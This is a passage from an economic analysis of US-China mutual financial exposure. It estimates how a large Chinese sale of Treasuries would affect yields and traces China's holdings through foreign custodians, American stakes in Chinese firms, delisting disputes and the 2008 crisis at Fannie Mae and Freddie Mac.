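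Most of this evidence came from Japan. When Beltran and colleagues tried to isolate China's purchases, using its trade balance and inflows of direct investment, they found no statistically significant effect, but the method was too weak there to show that China's purchases didn't matter. Ahmed and Rebucci object that Japan is more likely to intervene at particular points in the global business cycle, so its purchases may not be independent of American yields.

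Ahmed and Rebucci's own method relies on a change in 2008. After Lehman Brothers collapsed that September, foreign governments' purchases became more erratic, while American yields became steadier because the Federal Reserve was holding short-term rates near zero. When most of the surprises come from governments rather than the bond market, the data mainly reflect how purchases affect yields, rather than how yields affect purchases. Ahmed and Rebucci could therefore separate the two effects by comparing the years before and after the collapse. They also controlled for other countries' bond yields and for Federal Reserve policy.

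One study estimates that a $100 billion sale would immediately raise the five-year Treasury yield by 112 basis points and the ten-year yield by 125. The effect would halve within about six months, but the ten-year yield would still be about 50 basis points higher after a year.

These are the largest estimates in the main studies, and they depend heavily on the details of the model. An earlier draft, *Foreign Official Demand for U.S. Debt and U.S. Yields* (Ahmed and Rebucci, 2021), also used the 2008 change in volatility but estimated the effect at about 28 basis points for the five-year yield and 36 for the ten-year. The ten-year estimate more than tripled between the two versions.

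Another way to separate cause from effect is to check whether purchases and yields move in the same direction. A jump in foreign demand raises purchases and lowers yields, but when higher yields attract foreign buyers, both rise together. *Foreign treasury purchases and the yield curve* used this approach and found that when foreigners buy 1 percent of all outstanding Treasuries in a month, the ten-year yield falls by about 21 basis points. The effect was largest nearly a year after the purchase, whereas Ahmed and Rebucci found that it peaked within a month.

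Dilts Stedman (2025), in *The Changing Investor Composition of U.S. Treasuries, Part 1*, combined five studies for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. On average, they implied that a sale of $141 billion in a month would raise yields by 57 basis points, with estimates ranging from 25 to 101. She chose that amount because it is one standard deviation of foreigners' monthly flows. The average is only a rough guide because it combines short-run and long-run effects on bonds of different maturities.

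It may also be too high for an ordinary month. If monthly flows followed a bell curve centred on zero, foreigners would sell at least $141 billion about one month in six. Yet Dilts Stedman notes that a rise of 50 basis points in a month is among the largest 5 percent of changes on record. Sales of that size may be rarer than that, since foreigners have usually been net buyers. If they are not rarer, private investors or the Federal Reserve must usually offset much of the effect.

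### Selling $564 billion in a month

China held about $564 billion of Treasuries in September 2026, according to US Treasury data reported in Yicai Global's *China Cuts US Treasury Holdings in September to Lowest Level* (2026). That is four times $141 billion, so if China sold all of it in one month and the effect grew in proportion, yields would rise by four times 57 basis points, or 228. The ten-year yield was just under 5 percent on December 1, so it would rise above 7 percent, a level last seen in the 1990s.

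The other estimates give very different answers when scaled up in the same way.

| Study | Years studied | Rise in yields from a $100 billion sale (basis points) | Scaled to $564 billion (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnock and Warnock | 1984–2005 | 34–68 | 192–384 |
| Beltran and colleagues, at first | 1994–2007 | 40–60 | 226–338 |
| Beltran and colleagues, lasting effect | 1994–2007 | about 20 | about 113 |
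| Ahmed and Rebucci, ten-year yield at first | 1999–2018 | 125 | 705 |
| Dilts Stedman, average of five studies | various | about 40 | 228 |

China's own loss depends on the duration of its bonds, which is roughly the percentage by which their price falls when yields rise by one percentage point. Beltran and colleagues put the average maturity of the Treasuries and Agency bonds that foreigners hold at close to five years, which implies a duration of about 4.5. If China's bonds are similar, a rise of 2.28 percentage points would lower their price by about 10 percent, or $58 billion on the whole holding. But China would get better prices for the bonds it sold first, so if yields rose steadily through the month, it would lose about half as much, or $29 billion. If traders guessed on the first day that China was selling everything, the loss would be closer to $58 billion.

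Either loss is small for a state that Setser estimates has $5 trillion to $6 trillion of foreign assets. By comparison, the US government would pay an extra $23 billion a year on every $1 trillion it borrowed at the higher yields. China's other dollar bonds would also lose value, but China would recover that loss if it held them until they matured. The loss on the Treasuries would therefore do little to deter China from selling. Nye's argument that China would hurt itself badly has to rest mainly on the harm to its exports and on what a weaker dollar would do to the rest of its savings.

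The figure of 228 basis points could be much too high or much too low. The studies rely on ordinary months, none of which included a sale anywhere near this size. The dealers who buy bonds from large sellers can hold only so many while they look for other buyers, so a sale four times as large might raise yields more than four times as much. On the other hand, a ten-year Treasury that paid 7 percent would attract many investors who aren't interested at 5 percent.

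The market has also grown. Marketplace's *Foreign governments own fewer Treasurys these days. That's pushing interest rates up* (2026) puts the foreign share of US government debt at 25 percent. Foreigners held $9.24 trillion in September, so the total is about $37 trillion, and China's reported holdings are about 1.5 percent of it. *Foreign treasury purchases and the yield curve* found an effect of 21 basis points for each 1 percent of the debt, so selling all of China's holdings would raise the ten-year yield by only about 32 basis points. In Ahmed and Rebucci's model, $100 billion was 0.55 percent of the debt, so adjusting for the growth of the market would cut their figure in the table from 705 to about 350.

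China's reason for selling would also matter. Investors who saw it selling everything during a crisis over Taiwan might conclude that war was likely. They might then buy Treasuries for safety, as they have in many past crises, or sell them because the bond market was under attack. Beltran and colleagues warn that a sudden, massive sale could disrupt the market, and that much would depend on whether private investors still considered Treasuries safe.

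### The Federal Reserve as buyer

None of these calculations allows for a new response from the Federal Reserve. Suppose China sells $100 billion of Treasuries to dealers, and the Federal Reserve buys the same amount from them with new money, which it adds to the accounts banks hold with it. China now has $100 billion in dollar deposits, and the Federal Reserve has the bonds. Private investors own as many Treasuries as before, so they have no obvious reason to demand a higher yield.

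Some evidence suggests that the Federal Reserve would have to buy much more than China sold. According to Ahmed and Rebucci, most studies find that $100 billion of Fed purchases lowers long-term yields by only 5 to 15 basis points. At that rate, offsetting a 228-basis-point rise would take $1.5 trillion to $4.6 trillion of purchases.

But many of those studies measure the lasting effect of large programmes that investors had partly expected, while the 228 basis points is mostly an immediate effect. In Beltran and colleagues' comparison, the short-run effect of Federal Reserve purchases was 67 basis points per $100 billion, slightly more than their own estimate for foreign governments. So the Federal Reserve could probably offset most of the initial shock by buying about as much as China sold. Investors might still demand higher yields if they expected the purchases to cause inflation or thought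 the Federal Reserve would soon resell the bonds.

As Setser pointed out, such purchases would not stop the dollar from falling. China would still have $564 billion in cash to exchange for euros or another currency, and the Federal Reserve can't create euros to buy dollars. The Fed could raise interest rates to make dollars more attractive, but that would raise borrowing costs for Americans. The European Central Bank might buy dollars to hold down the euro.

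A weaker dollar would raise import prices and so add to inflation, which matters more when inflation is already high. In early December 2026, investors were certain that the Federal Reserve would raise rates again on December 9, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). If the Fed bought bonds to hold down long-term rates, it would be working against its own rate increases. A central bank can do both for a short time, but doing both for months would be much harder. In the autumn of 2022, the Bank of England bought British government bonds for about two weeks to stop a panic while it was raising rates to fight inflation.

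The government would also become more exposed to short-term interest rates. The Federal Reserve pays banks interest on the money they keep with it, at a rate that changes with its policy. If the Fed bought notes yielding 5 percent and later had to pay banks 6 percent to fight inflation, it would lose money on those notes and have less to pass on to the US Treasury.

In March 2020, the Federal Reserve had to deal with large foreign sales of Treasuries. As the pandemic spread, foreign investors sold about $300 billion in a month, of which foreign governments sold $150 billion to $200 billion. Some central banks wanted dollars to support their currencies or to lend to their own banks. American mutual funds and hedge funds were also selling to raise cash. The ten-year yield rose by 64 basis points between March 9 and March 18, even though investors usually buy Treasuries when they are frightened.

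Ahmed and Rebucci estimate that foreign governments' sales put roughly 60 basis points of upward pressure on yields. They had only monthly data, so they assumed that a third of the governments' sales for the month, or $50 billion to $67 billion, took place in those ten days. Beltran and colleagues' short-run estimates imply that the same sales would have raised yields by only 20 to 40 basis points. Other investors were selling too, so the governments may have added much less pressure than Ahmed and Rebucci suggest.

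The Federal Reserve announced on March 15, 2020, that it would buy at least $500 billion of Treasuries, but yields kept rising for several days. On March 23 it removed the limit on its purchases. At its fastest, it bought $75 billion a day, a rate that would cover all of China's reported 2026 holdings in eight working days. By the end of the month, the ten-year yield had fallen from about 1.2 percent to 0.7 percent.

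This is strong evidence that the Federal Reserve can stop a run on Treasuries, even if its first promise isn't enough. But it is little evidence of how a Chinese sale would affect the dollar or inflation. The foreign central banks were selling Treasuries because they needed dollars, so the dollar rose, and the Federal Reserve could help by lending them more. A Chinese government that wanted to get rid of its dollars would have no use for such a loan. Inflation was also low during the earlier run.

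### China's sales in 2015 and 2016

China has already sold dollar assets on a large scale, though not to put pressure on the United States. On August 11, 2015, its central bank lowered the renminbi's official exchange rate by almost 2 percent. People in China expected the currency to fall further and hurried to move money abroad, and Chinese companies paid off their dollar debts. To keep the renminbi from falling too fast, the central bank sold dollars and bought renminbi, after doing the opposite for most of the previous decade.

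China's reserves fell by about $510 billion in 2015 and another $320 billion in 2016. Part of the decline occurred because the euros and other currencies it held lost value against the dollar, and some of the assets it sold were not Treasuries. The US count of China's Treasury holdings misses some of its sales because China is thought to have held many Treasuries through a custodian in Belgium. The combined Treasury holdings attributed to China and Belgium fell by about $400 billion over the two years.

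Treasury yields showed no sign of a crisis. In August 2015, when China's reserves dropped by more than $90 billion, the ten-year yield ended the month almost where it had started. In July 2016 it fell to a then-record low below 1.4 percent. It rose sharply after the American election that November, but finished the year only about 30 basis points higher than at the end of 2014. The Federal Reserve wasn't adding to its bond holdings, and it raised short-term rates in both 2015 and 2016.

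Beltran and colleagues' estimate of the lasting effect would imply that $400 billion of sales raised yields by about 80 basis points. American yields fell instead, though they might have fallen further without China's sales. The fears about China's economy that drove money out of the country also made investors elsewhere want safe bonds, and the central banks of Europe and Japan were buying so many of their own governments' bonds that investors there sought better returns in America. Ahmed and Rebucci included these years in their data and still found a large effect, because other causes explain much of the movement in yields in their model.

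The sales in 2015 and 2016 also left far more money in dollars than an attack would. China was selling dollars to its own companies and citizens, who wanted them to repay loans or buy assets abroad. An attack would need other buyers for the dollars. It would also push the renminbi up, whereas the earlier sales only slowed its fall. Pettis's warning that selling would ruin Chinese exporters therefore applies when the renminbi is stable or rising, but selling Treasuries may not hurt exporters at all when large amounts of money are leaving China.

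The episode does establish that China could sell several hundred billion dollars of Treasuries over two years, with little help from the Federal Reserve, while American borrowing costs stayed low. That counts against the fear that any large sale must cause a crash. It also means that China can reduce its exposure to the United States without much harm to itself, as long as it sells slowly and other investors want the bonds.

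### The high yields of 2026

American yields rose in 2026 while China's reported holdings fell, but the timing alone does not show that China caused the rise. Those holdings fell from $699.7 billion in August 2025 to $590.7 billion a year later, according to EconoTimes' *China-Attributed U.S. Treasury Holdings Fall to $590.7 Billion* (2026). In mid-September the ten-year yield reached its highest level since 2007, which China Daily's *US 10-year treasury yield hits highest level since 2007 amid inflation fears* (2026) attributed to inflation and expected rate increases. A week later the 30-year yield reached 5.44 percent, its highest since 2004, according to CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out, and what it means*.

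Even if China had sold the full $109 billion, Beltran and colleagues' estimate implies a lasting effect on yields of only about 22 basis points, and less in today's larger market. But some of the decline came from falling prices, because China's holdings are counted at market value and shrink when yields rise, even if it sells nothing. Yicai's *中国继续大减美债 比利时和加拿大加仓* (2026) reports that an index of Treasury prices fell 2.2 percent in September. That would have taken about $13 billion off China's holdings, nearly half of that month's $27 billion decline. Some analysts also thought that China was trading some American securities through other countries, such as Canada.

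The figures for all foreign holders were even more misleading. Their reported holdings fell by $75.5 billion in September, even though they bought $80.7 billion more notes and bonds than they sold, according to EconoTimes' *Foreign Treasury Holdings Fall $75.5 Billion Despite September Net Purchases* (2026).

Some Chinese commercial banks were buying Treasuries. Ya Libnan's *In a shift in strategy Chinese banks are buying US Treasuries* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report, describes banks that offered customers 3 to 4 percent on dollar deposits and put the money into Treasuries when the ten-year yield was 4.76 percent. Reuters could not establish how much they had bought. The banks were responding to high American yields, so in this case yields affected Chinese demand rather than the reverse.

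Foreign governments have probably made American borrowing more expensive, mainly because they stopped adding to their Treasury holdings. Dilts Stedman found that, taken together, they had neither accumulated nor sold many Treasuries since 2013, while the US government kept borrowing. Private investors, who care more about yield, had to buy the new debt. Jesse Schreger, an economist who wrote with Clayton about China's power, told Marketplace that the United States no longer gets the discount it had when foreign central banks were eager buyers. Marketplace also attributed higher borrowing costs to higher Federal Reserve rates, inflation and heavy borrowing by the government and technology companies.

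Because of those other causes, we can't infer the effect of Chinese sales from the level of yields. The dollar is a better clue, because it should have weakened if investors were fleeing American assets. In early October, Marketplace reported that the dollar was at its strongest in 18 months.

The rise in yields gives some idea of how much pressure the United States can withstand. Between early September and September 24, the ten-year yield rose from 4.76 percent to almost 5.15 percent, about the initial increase Beltran and colleagues would expect from a foreign sale of $65 billion to $100 billion. Mortgages became more expensive, but at the end of November a J.P. Morgan strategist still described the economy as resilient and the labour market as being at full employment. A rise of 228 basis points would be far more painful, especially for a government that already has to refinance its debt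 at about 5 percent.

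## How much each side had at stake, and how it shrank

In September 2026 the US government attributed about $564 billion of Treasuries to China, 43 percent of the November 2013 peak. Other foreigners had bought heavily, so China's share of all foreign holdings fell further, from about 23 percent to 6 percent. On these figures, Beijing has much less to lose from a fall in Treasury prices than when Nye made his quip about knees and ankles. But the figures omit bonds that China keeps outside the United States, and they cover only China's side of the mutual exposure. Americans had very little at risk in China in 2004, but several hundred billion dollars by the late 2010s.

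### The decline since 2013

| Date | China's reported Treasuries ($ billion) | Share of all foreign holdings |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 1,317 | 23% |
| December 2016 | 1,058 | 18% |
| April 2022 | about 1,000 | 13% |
| June 2025 | 731 | 8% |
| June 2026 | 633 | 7% |
| September 2026 | 564 | 6% |

China sold bonds in 2015 and 2016 to support the renminbi, and then its reported holdings changed little for several years. They still stood at $1 trillion in April 2022 (Ma 2026, *Official data show China is dumping more U.S. Treasury debt*). Since then they have fallen almost continuously. Britain overtook China as the second-largest foreign holder in March 2025, and Yicai Global reports that the September 2026 figure was the lowest since July 2008.

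The later decline in China's holdings began as bond prices were falling sharply. In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates faster than it had in four decades, and Treasuries lost about 12 percent of their value. China's reported holdings, which started the year at $1.07 trillion, fell by about $200 billion. A 12 percent loss on that starting amount is almost $130 billion, so well over half of the drop may have come from lower prices rather than sales.

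Treasuries are also only part of what China owns in the United States. Setser calculates that all of its visible American financial assets were worth 30 percent of its GDP in the middle of 2008 and less than 10 percent at the end of 2023. Growth in the Chinese economy accounts for nearly all of that change. In 2008, 30 percent of China's $4 trillion GDP was $1.2 trillion. In June 2025 China held $1.279 trillion of American securities, less than 7 percent of its GDP, based on the US Treasury's annual survey as reported in EconoTimes' *Treasury Data Show Mainland China’s U.S. Securities Holdings Fell 31%* (2026). China had about as many dollars at stake as in 2008, but losing them all would have been less than a quarter as large a loss relative to its economy.

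The survey also gives some idea of what China sold. Between June 2015 and June 2025, China's holdings of long-term American debt fell from $1.510 trillion to $859 billion, while the value of its American shares rose slightly, from $330.5 billion to $344.5 billion. The S&P 500 index roughly tripled over those ten years, so a portfolio that matched it would have grown to about $1 trillion. Unless their shares did much worse than the index, Chinese investors must have sold about two-thirds of them or moved them to accounts in other countries.

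### Bonds in Belgium and Canada

The official count comes mainly from custodians and dealers in the United States, and the U.S. Treasury's *Major Foreign Holders of Treasury Securities* warns that the count may not attribute bonds in overseas accounts to their real owners. If China's central bank keeps a Treasury note with Euroclear, a large custodian in Brussels, the count will normally list it as Belgian.

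For years Setser treated most of Belgium's Treasuries as Chinese, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Finding China in the U.S. TIC Data* gives his reasons. Belgian institutions bought almost no Treasuries directly; the bonds were bought in London, Paris or Hong Kong and then moved to Belgium. The agency that manages China's reserves owned a stake in Belgium-based Euroclear. Most persuasively, Belgium's holdings rose and fell with China's reserves from 2010 to 2016, including when China was selling heavily.

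That pattern has since disappeared. Treasuries have piled up in Belgium, Luxembourg, France and Britain since about 2020, and the Belgian holdings now move like the others. Setser thinks China now spreads its bonds among several custodians, partly because the freeze on Russia's reserves drew attention to Euroclear and its rule for frozen bonds. When a frozen bond matures, Euroclear puts the money in a deposit that pays the owner no interest.

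In his new estimate, Setser assumes that China owns 20 percent of the Treasuries held in those four countries, and he also tries 30 percent to show how uncertain this is. The four countries held about $2.25 trillion in June 2026. Adding 20 percent of that to China's official figure gives about $1.08 trillion, and adding 30 percent gives about $1.31 trillion. Setser leaves out short-term bills, so his totals would be somewhat lower. The higher figure nearly equals the official peak in 2013, but that peak would also rise if it included Chinese bonds held in Belgium, where total Treasury holdings were already roughly $200 billion.

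Agency bonds are even harder to trace. China's visible holdings dropped from more than $250 billion to about $150 billion, but holdings in Canada, Luxembourg and France jumped over the same period. None of these three had been a big buyer before; the main foreign buyers were Japan, Taiwan and China. Setser's preferred estimate of China's true holdings is around $300 billion. Counting everything in Canada and the European centres would bring the total to $500 billion, but he thinks this is too high because it would probably mean China was increasing the dollar share of its reserves.

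Treasuries held in Canada became the subject of a public argument in October 2026. Ma reported that these holdings had risen from $169 billion to $465 billion in five years, while those in Belgium had gone from $228 billion to $490.5 billion. Some people on Wall Street suspected that China was behind the Canadian increase. Setser said the evidence for this was especially strong for Agency bonds, because Canada's holdings of them had jumped so suddenly.

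Three analysts at National Bank of Canada called this a conspiracy theory, according to a report on the Chinese news portal China.com. They said that Canadian investors' holdings of foreign bonds had grown by almost 500 billion Canadian dollars in five years, and that about half of the increase came from revaluation and exchange rates. Canadian banks, hedge funds and other financial firms had their own reasons to buy the rest. The analysts also thought it far-fetched that such tightly regulated banks could conceal Chinese ownership.

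Exchange rates do little to explain the $296 billion rise in Canada's recorded Treasury holdings. The American count is in US dollars, so a weaker Canadian dollar can't inflate it, and Treasury prices fell over those five years. New purchases came to about 250 billion Canadian dollars, or roughly 180 billion US dollars, which is well short of the rise in Treasuries alone. The two sets of statistics may not cover the same investors, but some of the added Treasuries could belong to investors outside Canada.

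However, the Treasuries held in Canada fluctuate too much to look like a central bank's reserves. They rose by $94 billion between July and September 2025 and fell by $72 billion in January 2026 alone. Hedge funds and banks trade on that scale, but a central bank hiding its reserves would be unlikely to. The evidence that China holds Agency bonds through Canada is therefore stronger than the evidence that it holds Treasuries there, though neither is conclusive.

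Moving bonds from New York to Brussels does not protect China from the losses it would cause itself by selling, because the price would fall just as much in either place. It may offer some protection against a freeze, because Washington would have to find the bonds and might need another government's help, as it had when it acted against Russia.

### The dollars outside the reserves

When Chinese exporters sell dollars, the buyer may be the central bank or a state bank, but only the central bank's purchases show up in China's reserves. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Three Questions About China’s Hidden Foreign Exchange Assets*, Setser estimated that the central bank and state banks together had bought $500 billion to $600 billion of foreign currency in the previous twelve months, of which only about $50 billion appeared on the central bank's balance sheet. Since 2018 the unexplained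 gap has grown to $1 trillion.

Missing interest is another sign of hidden reserves. Reserves of about $3 trillion should earn roughly $100 billion a year, or about $1 trillion over a decade, but the foreign currency on the central bank's balance sheet has barely changed since the end of 2016. The central bank may have sold the interest or passed it to state funds and banks. It denies having hidden reserves, but Setser doubts the denial because somebody is buying dollars when the renminbi is strong and selling them when it is weak, as a central bank would.

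The Chinese state, including state banks and investment funds, holds at least $5.5 trillion in foreign assets, according to another Council on Foreign Relations analysis. In dollars, that is more than twice the mid-2008 total, but relative to China's GDP it has fallen from about half to less than a third. So the amount that the United States and its allies might be able to freeze together has shrunk much less than the official Treasury count implies. Some of these assets, though, are loans to poor countries, which Washington couldn't easily freeze.

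### American money in China

The first large American financial stakes in China were in its state banks. After the Asian financial crisis, Beijing repaired the banks' finances and looked for foreign investors. In 2005 Bank of America paid $3 billion for about 9 percent of China Construction Bank. In 2006 Goldman Sachs paid $2.6 billion for 5.75 percent of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), then the largest investment in Goldman's history, according to Setser. Together the two stakes cost $5.6 billion, equal to about half a percent of China's reserves at the end of 2006.

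These shareholdings didn't last long either. Bank of America began selling in early 2009, when the financial crisis had left it short of capital, and both banks sold their last shares in 2013. Both made large profits, and neither sold because of a dispute between Washington and Beijing.

American investors had by then found a bigger route into China, through shell companies in the Caribbean. Chinese law restricted foreign ownership of internet companies, but those companies wanted foreign money. In 2000 Sina, a web portal, got around the restrictions by leaving its restricted Chinese business under Chinese ownership. A Cayman Islands company sold shares to Americans and used a Chinese subsidiary to sign contracts that gave it the business's profits. According to The Wire China's *China's Shell Game* (2021), other startups took Beijing's inaction as tacit approval and copied the structure.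 Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were among them.

An American who buys Alibaba shares in New York therefore owns part of a Cayman company that has contracts with businesses in China. NBER's *Chinese Firms Access Foreign Capital in International Tax Havens* explains that international accounting rules treat such contracts as equivalent to ownership, while the companies tell Chinese regulators that Chinese residents fully own the businesses in China. It is unclear whether the contracts are legal and enforceable.

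This matters for the theory of hostages because Beijing could wipe out the foreign shareholders by having a court declare the contracts void, without seizing a single factory. The businesses' Chinese owners would keep what the foreigners lost, much as the United States would save money by refusing to repay the Treasuries China holds. Chinese companies would then find it very hard to raise money abroad, which gives Beijing a good reason not to do it.

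The shell companies also hid the size of the American stake. Official statistics counted a share in a Cayman company as an investment in the Cayman Islands. In *Redrawing the Map of Global Capital Flows*, Coppola, Maggiori and colleagues matched securities issued in tax havens to the parent companies behind them, and found that American accounts understated the country's position in Chinese firms by nearly $600 billion. China's accounts overstated its net foreign assets by about 50 percent, so an official $1.5 trillion would really have been about $1 trillion.

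The practice kept growing. Clayton, Coppola and colleagues (2023), in *China's Growing Presence in Tax Havens*, found that by 2020 Chinese firms accounted for more than 60 percent of all shares issued from such offshore centres. The exposure had become much more mutual than when Summers described it, although China's was still larger.

Threatening American shareholders nevertheless gives Beijing little leverage over American foreign policy. The Chinese government both owns its reserves and decides whether to blockade Taiwan, whereas a teachers' pension fund that owns Alibaba shares can only complain to the officials who decide whether to sell Taiwan weapons. In July 2021 Beijing banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects, and the tutoring companies listed on American exchanges lost most of their value within days. Americans lost a lot of money, but the two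 governments did not treat it as a serious dispute.

### Chinese companies in New York

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, counted 248 Chinese companies on the main American exchanges in May 2021, worth $2.1 trillion in total. By September 2022, the total value had fallen to $775 billion. Two reasons were Beijing's new rules for technology companies and the risk that Washington would force the companies off the exchanges.

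That risk came from a dispute over audits. A public board inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American exchanges. China refused to let the board see audit papers on Chinese territory, arguing that the papers might contain state secrets. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on the Nasdaq, revealed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. In December Congress passed a law to ban trading in a company's shares if the board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years.

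By the summer of 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission had identified more than 150 companies whose auditors the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board couldn't inspect. The two countries signed an agreement on August 26, and American inspectors spent that autumn examining audit papers in Hong Kong. In December the board announced that it had obtained full access for the first time.

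China gave way on something it had resisted for more than a decade. Carrying out the threat would also have hurt American shareholders, so it might have been hard to believe if it had depended on a president to act. But Congress had already set the deadline, so Beijing couldn't rely on a president's reluctance. The United States could use the shares as a threat because Chinese companies valued their access to New York, even though in most discussions of hostages the shares would count as American property within China's reach.

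Beijing also reduced what it had at risk. Two weeks before the agreement, PetroChina, Sinopec, China Life and two other state-controlled companies announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Among private companies, Alibaba had added a Hong Kong listing in 2019, JD.com and NetEase in 2020, and Baidu in 2021. If the New York exchanges expelled these companies, their American shareholders could convert their holdings into shares that trade in Hong Kong.

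The threat returned in April 2025, during the tariff dispute, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent declined to rule out removing Chinese companies from American exchanges. The 286 Chinese companies then listed were worth about $1.1 trillion. Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that Americans might have to sell about $800 billion of Chinese shares in the extreme case that they could no longer own any. If Chinese investors had to leave American markets too, they would sell about $1.7 trillion, including $1.3 trillion of bonds.

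By those estimates, the amount at risk equals about 3 percent of GDP for the United States and about 9 percent for China. Delisting Chinese companies in New York would not alone force anything like $800 billion of sales, because so many of their shares already trade in Hong Kong. For sales on that scale, Washington would have to forbid Americans to own the shares.

### Why China diversified

China began moving away from dollars long before it had much reason to expect a freeze. Dollar assets fell from 79 percent of its reserves in 2005 to about 59 percent in 2015, according to Setser's figures. The share has changed much less since, and he estimates it is now between 50 and 55 percent.

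Criticism at home was one of the early reasons. Chinese nationalists complained that China was lending to its main rival, while American officials complained that it was buying dollars to hold down the renminbi. Setser draws on a history of China's state funds by the political economist Zongyuan Zoe Liu, who found that even before the 2008 crisis, Chinese leaders worried that the public would blame them for financing unsound American policies.

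The other early reason was poor returns. The dollar lost about 25 percent against other major currencies between 2002 and 2006, and Treasuries paid little interest. When China's reserves passed $3 trillion in March 2011, calls grew for the government to put them to better use. The central bank governor, Zhou Xiaochuan, said publicly that China had more than it needed.

The government gave some of the money to the China Investment Corporation, which now has more than $300 billion of foreign investments, and used some to finance two state banks that lend abroad, the China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of China. Setser cites a count by the research group AidData that puts the two banks' lending at $900 billion, which is comparable to China's lending to the US Treasury. The loans paid for ports, railways and power stations in poorer countries and gave Beijing influence there, which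 its Treasury holdings had not given it in Washington.

These loans are much safer from an American freeze, but borrowers can still default. Zambia and Sri Lanka did, and China had to negotiate alongside other creditors within limits set by the IMF. Its influence in both countries faded. Treasury notes were dull and politically embarrassing to hold, but until 2022 China had little reason to doubt that it would be paid.

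China's gold purchases are small relative to its reserves and have received more attention than they deserve. Its disclosed purchases since the freeze on Russia's reserves total a little over 10 million ounces, according to Setser's post on custodians. At $4,000 an ounce, they would be worth a little over $40 billion, slightly more than 1 percent of China's $3.5 trillion of reserves. Most of the rise in the value of China's gold came from a higher price. Many analysts suspect that the central bank has bought more than it discloses, but even purchases several times the disclosed amount would leave most of the reserves in foreign bonds and deposits.

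Fear of sanctions mattered most after 2022, and it seems to have changed where China keeps its dollars more than how many it has. China's bonds began to disappear from American custodians soon after the freeze on Russia's reserves. Setser doubts that China also cut its dollar share by much, because that share was already low and dollar bonds pay more than the alternatives. Ma mentions a newer concern, that American politicians might gain influence over the Federal Reserve, in *Amid geopolitical uncertainty, China trims US Treasury holdings to 18-year low*, a 2026 South China Morning Post report.

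### Hostages that leave before the fight

Any balance that depends on bonds or shares has a serious weakness, because owners can sell their bonds, and usually their shares, when relations grow worse. In a medieval exchange of hostages, a king couldn't simply bring his son home when that happened.

Suppose China holds $1 trillion that the United States could seize, and believes there is a 50 percent chance that it would do so if China blockaded Taiwan. China's expected loss from a blockade is then $500 billion. If relations deteriorate and China moves $800 billion to places where the United States can't seize it, the expected loss falls to $200 billion, even if China now considers seizure of the rest certain. The threat is then a weaker deterrent, even though China finds it more credible.

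Russia did something like this. Its reported Treasuries fell from $96 billion in March 2018 to $15 billion two months later, after new American sanctions on Russian businessmen and companies. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Washington had few Russian Treasuries left to freeze. The freeze still hurt because Russia had put much of its money in euros and other currencies of American allies, a mistake that a more cautious government might avoid.

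The United States and China show signs of the same behaviour. Chinese bonds have moved to other custodians, Chinese state companies have delisted from New York, and in 2024 the retirement plan for US federal employees switched its international fund to an index without Chinese shares. Washington has also restricted investment in some Chinese technology companies. Each step makes sense for the side that takes it, but leaves that side with less to lose in the next dispute.

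Hostility explains only part of the decline. China cut its dollar share most between 2005 and 2015, when relations were much better than now, and the American banks sold their Chinese stakes to raise money. A balance can therefore weaken simply because investors find better uses for their money. That may be harder to prevent than deliberate withdrawal, because it can happen when nobody is planning a conflict.

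A rush by China to sell its American assets might warn Washington of a conflict, but the signal is unreliable because custodians can hide who owns the assets. The fall in China's reported holdings since 2022 could reflect preparation for a conflict, a change of custodian or lower bond prices, and American officials may not be able to tell which in time to respond.

The best argument that some exposure will survive is that China can't bring its savings home while it runs a trade surplus. Its goods surplus was a record $1.2 trillion in 2025 and $938 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Ma suggests some of the money may be returning to the Treasury market through foreign custodians.

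This is right about China's exposure to the world as a whole, but it is much less informative about China's exposure to the United States. China can lend to Brazil, build a car factory in Hungary or let its citizens buy property in Singapore, and all of these use up the surplus. If Brazil, for example, puts the dollars it borrows into Treasuries, the United States still gets its financing, but Brazil owns the bonds and China has a claim on Brazil, which a freeze on Chinese assets in New York wouldn't affect.

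Who in China owns the claim also matters. When the central bank bought nearly all the dollars, one government had both the savings and the power to start a conflict. Tooze (2026), in *The risk of unwind*, describes how that system has faded. Foreign central banks and governments bought a very large share of new Treasuries between 2000 and 2009, but trade surpluses and official purchases are now much less closely linked, and more of the money passes through private investors. Beijing might care less about a private exporter's bank account in London than about its own reserves, though it could hardly ignore millions of citizens losing their savings.

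Setser thinks Chinese state banks affect the Treasury market most by lending dollars that end up financing hedge funds' purchases of Treasuries. The hedge fund owns the bond and takes the loss if its price falls. If a Chinese bank declined to renew a short-term loan, the fund might have to sell its Treasuries, but the bank would normally get its dollars back in full. China could thus put pressure on the Treasury market without selling its own bonds at a loss, and that loss was supposed to be the most direct restraint on it.

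## The test of 2008

Mutual exposure came closest to being tested in the summer and autumn of 2008, when the American mortgage market was collapsing. Washington feared that China would sell its Agency bonds, and Beijing feared that Washington would let the companies behind them fail. Setser calls this "the true balance of financial terror".

### Why two mortgage companies mattered

The US government created Fannie Mae in 1938 to buy mortgages from lenders, and in 1968 turned it into a private corporation with a charter from Congress (Thompson 2009, *The Political Origins of the Financial Crisis*). Suppose a bank lends a family $200,000 to buy a house. Fannie Mae buys the mortgage, which gives the bank money for another loan. Fannie Mae then either keeps the mortgage and pays for it by selling its own bonds, or bundles it with others into a security and guarantees the payments. Either way,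 Fannie Mae loses money if the family stops paying.

Freddie Mac, like Fannie Mae, bundled mortgages into securities. By 2008 many families had stopped paying their mortgages, and private firms had almost stopped bundling them. Americans who wanted to buy a house therefore depended more than ever on these two companies, which were running short of capital.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had $5.4 trillion of securities outstanding, $1.7 trillion of them held outside the United States, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson said in an interview in the BBC's *Russia 'planned Wall Street bear raid'*. China was the largest foreign holder. A Wall Street Journal report, which Setser discussed in CFR's *Read Dean, Areddy and Ng on the management of China's reserves*, put its exposure to the two companies at nearly $400 billion. That was about 7 percent of their securities and nearly a quarter of those held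 abroad. China's other Agency bonds came from similar but less troubled institutions.

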